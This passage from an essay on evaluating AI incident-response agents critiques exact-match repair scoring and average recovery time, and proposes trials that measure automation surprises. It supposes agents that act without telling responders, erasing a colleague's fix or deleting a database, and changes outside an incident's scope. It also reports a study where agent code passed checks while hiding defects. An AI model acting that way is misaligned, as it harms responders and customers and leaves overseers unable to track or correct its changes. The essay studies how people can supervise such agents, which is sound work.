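An agent must name the exact repair to get credit. If the engineers ended an outage by restoring version 41 of the checkout software, an agent that answers "roll back" without naming the program and the version gets none. A language model separately grades the investigation against the steps that experts took. This is a good way to catch vague or inaccurate repairs, though the white paper gives no scores for AI Operator.

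However, matching the engineers' repair doesn't show that an agent can work with engineers. Suppose one agent announces the rollback, checks that nobody else is changing checkout and waits for a colleague to finish. Another restores version 41 without telling anyone and erases a fix that a responder released a minute earlier. Both get full marks for the repair because they chose the same program and version. The people in a replay can't object, misunderstand or start a conflicting repair, because their actions are already fixed.

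Exact matching also gives a zero to every answer that differs from the engineers' repair, so an agent that safely moves traffic away from the faulty version scores the same as one that deletes a database. That repair may not have been the best one available.

### Why average recovery time is a weak measure

The metric mean time to recover or repair (MTTR) came from manufacturing. According to Dark Reading, it described repairs to physical parts, which took fairly consistent amounts of time. Outages vary much more in length, since most are short and a few last many hours.

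Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, used the VOID's public incident reports to show how unreliable the average incident duration can be. A few very long outages pull up the mean. According to ITOps Times, the database's 2021 report, covering 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, found the durations so skewed that the mean represented them poorly.

Suppose the online shop has 25 incidents in a month. Twenty-four last 30 minutes and one lasts ten hours, so the average is 52.8 minutes. The next month all 25 last 30 minutes, and the average falls by 43%. If the shop had bought an agent between the two months, the agent would appear to have caused the drop.

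In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), Hochstein simulated 25 incident durations for each month, always drawing from the same distribution. The monthly average started below 5 minutes, jumped to about 12 in the third month, improved steadily until the eighth and became much worse in the twelfth. These changes were random, but a manager could easily have invented a reason for each one.

In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič also used simulations and concluded that average time to recover or mitigate is poorly suited to judging trends in outages. This doesn't invalidate Google's 10% result, because an A/B test compares two groups over the same period. Most companies have too few incidents to make such a test reliable, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google has enough.

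In the 17-week trial at AWS, the average time to resolve an alarm ticket varied widely from week to week. D'Antonio and Xie saw it fall from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth, and suggested that the agent might be working. In the second half of the trial, with the agent still in use, the average was 0.95 days one week and 8.8 the next. The overall average rose slightly, from 4.2 days in the first half to 4.7 in the second. The trial had no comparison group without the agent, and the ticket system didn't record the time to diagnosis, which the agent would most likely have reduced. The engineers said the agent helped them resolve issues faster, and they may be right, but these averages can't confirm it or rule it out.

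Even an accurate average can hide harm, as in the earlier example of Kalache's prediction. The invented figures below cover 100 incidents at the shop and also show how many payments fail each minute.

| Incidents | Failed payments per minute | Duration before the agent | Duration with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minor | 5 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 17 moderate | 20 | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
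| 3 severe | 100 | 300 minutes | **480 minutes** |

The average duration falls 28%, from 35.2 minutes to 25.2, and the median falls from 20 minutes to 5. But failed payments rise 35%, from 118,400 to 159,600. The shop would see this increase if it counted failed payments, though three severe outages are too few to tell whether the agent made them longer or the shop was unlucky.

Duration is also a poor measure of what an outage was like for the responders. In slides hosted by USENIX, Nash quotes the observation that two incidents of the same length can differ dramatically in how surprising and uncertain they are. Instead of the average, Nash proposed measuring whether services meet their reliability targets, recording how much effort coordination takes and studying near misses. A near miss with an agent might be a harmful rollback that somebody stopped in time, which would barely change the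 recovery time.

### What a better trial would record

Surprises may be too rare to study by waiting for them. If an agent seriously surprised its responders in 2% of incidents, a trial of 50 incidents would have a 36% chance of including no serious surprises (0.98 to the 50th power). A company could instead simulate outages and plant the surprises, much as researchers planted wrong predictions for nurses in joint activity testing.

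The trial would assign teams at random to work without an agent, with one that is right, or with one that makes a wrong diagnosis or a harmful change. The teams shouldn't know which kind of agent they have. It would record at least these five things:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Unexpected actions | Pause at random moments, ask what the agent will do next, and compare the answers with its log |
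| Time to notice | From the unexpected action until a responder mentions it or reacts to it |
| Time to regain control | From the first attempt to intervene until the agent has stopped and somebody can correctly list its changes |
| Understanding | Ask each responder separately what is broken, what has changed and who is working on what |
| Results when the agent is wrong | Report duration and customer harm separately for right, wrong and harmful agents |

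The unexpected actions should include omissions, such as an agent that waits for approval while everyone thinks the repair is running. People who expect questions about the agent during pauses will watch it more closely, so some teams should go through the exercise without pauses and answer the questions only at the end.

Current benchmarks already collect some of the data needed to measure automation surprises. SRE-Marathon records the share of an agent's changes that fall outside the services affected by the incident, which reached 35% for one agent. However, whether a change is in scope doesn't determine whether it surprises anyone, so researchers also have to ask the people involved.

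No exercise published in 2026 appears to have recorded all five measures while engineers responded to an outage. In the closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed the checks. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked, their heart signals, how confident they felt and whether they found the defect.

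Participants easily spotted the faulty code when a check failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect but remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Researchers who measured only confidence or activity would have concluded that participants were supervising the agent well.

The experiment used short programming tasks, without colleagues or a failing service, so its results may not carry over to outages. But responders face a similar situation when an agent clears an alert without fixing the fault. A trial of response agents should include that case and measure how long someone takes to notice that customers still can't pay.
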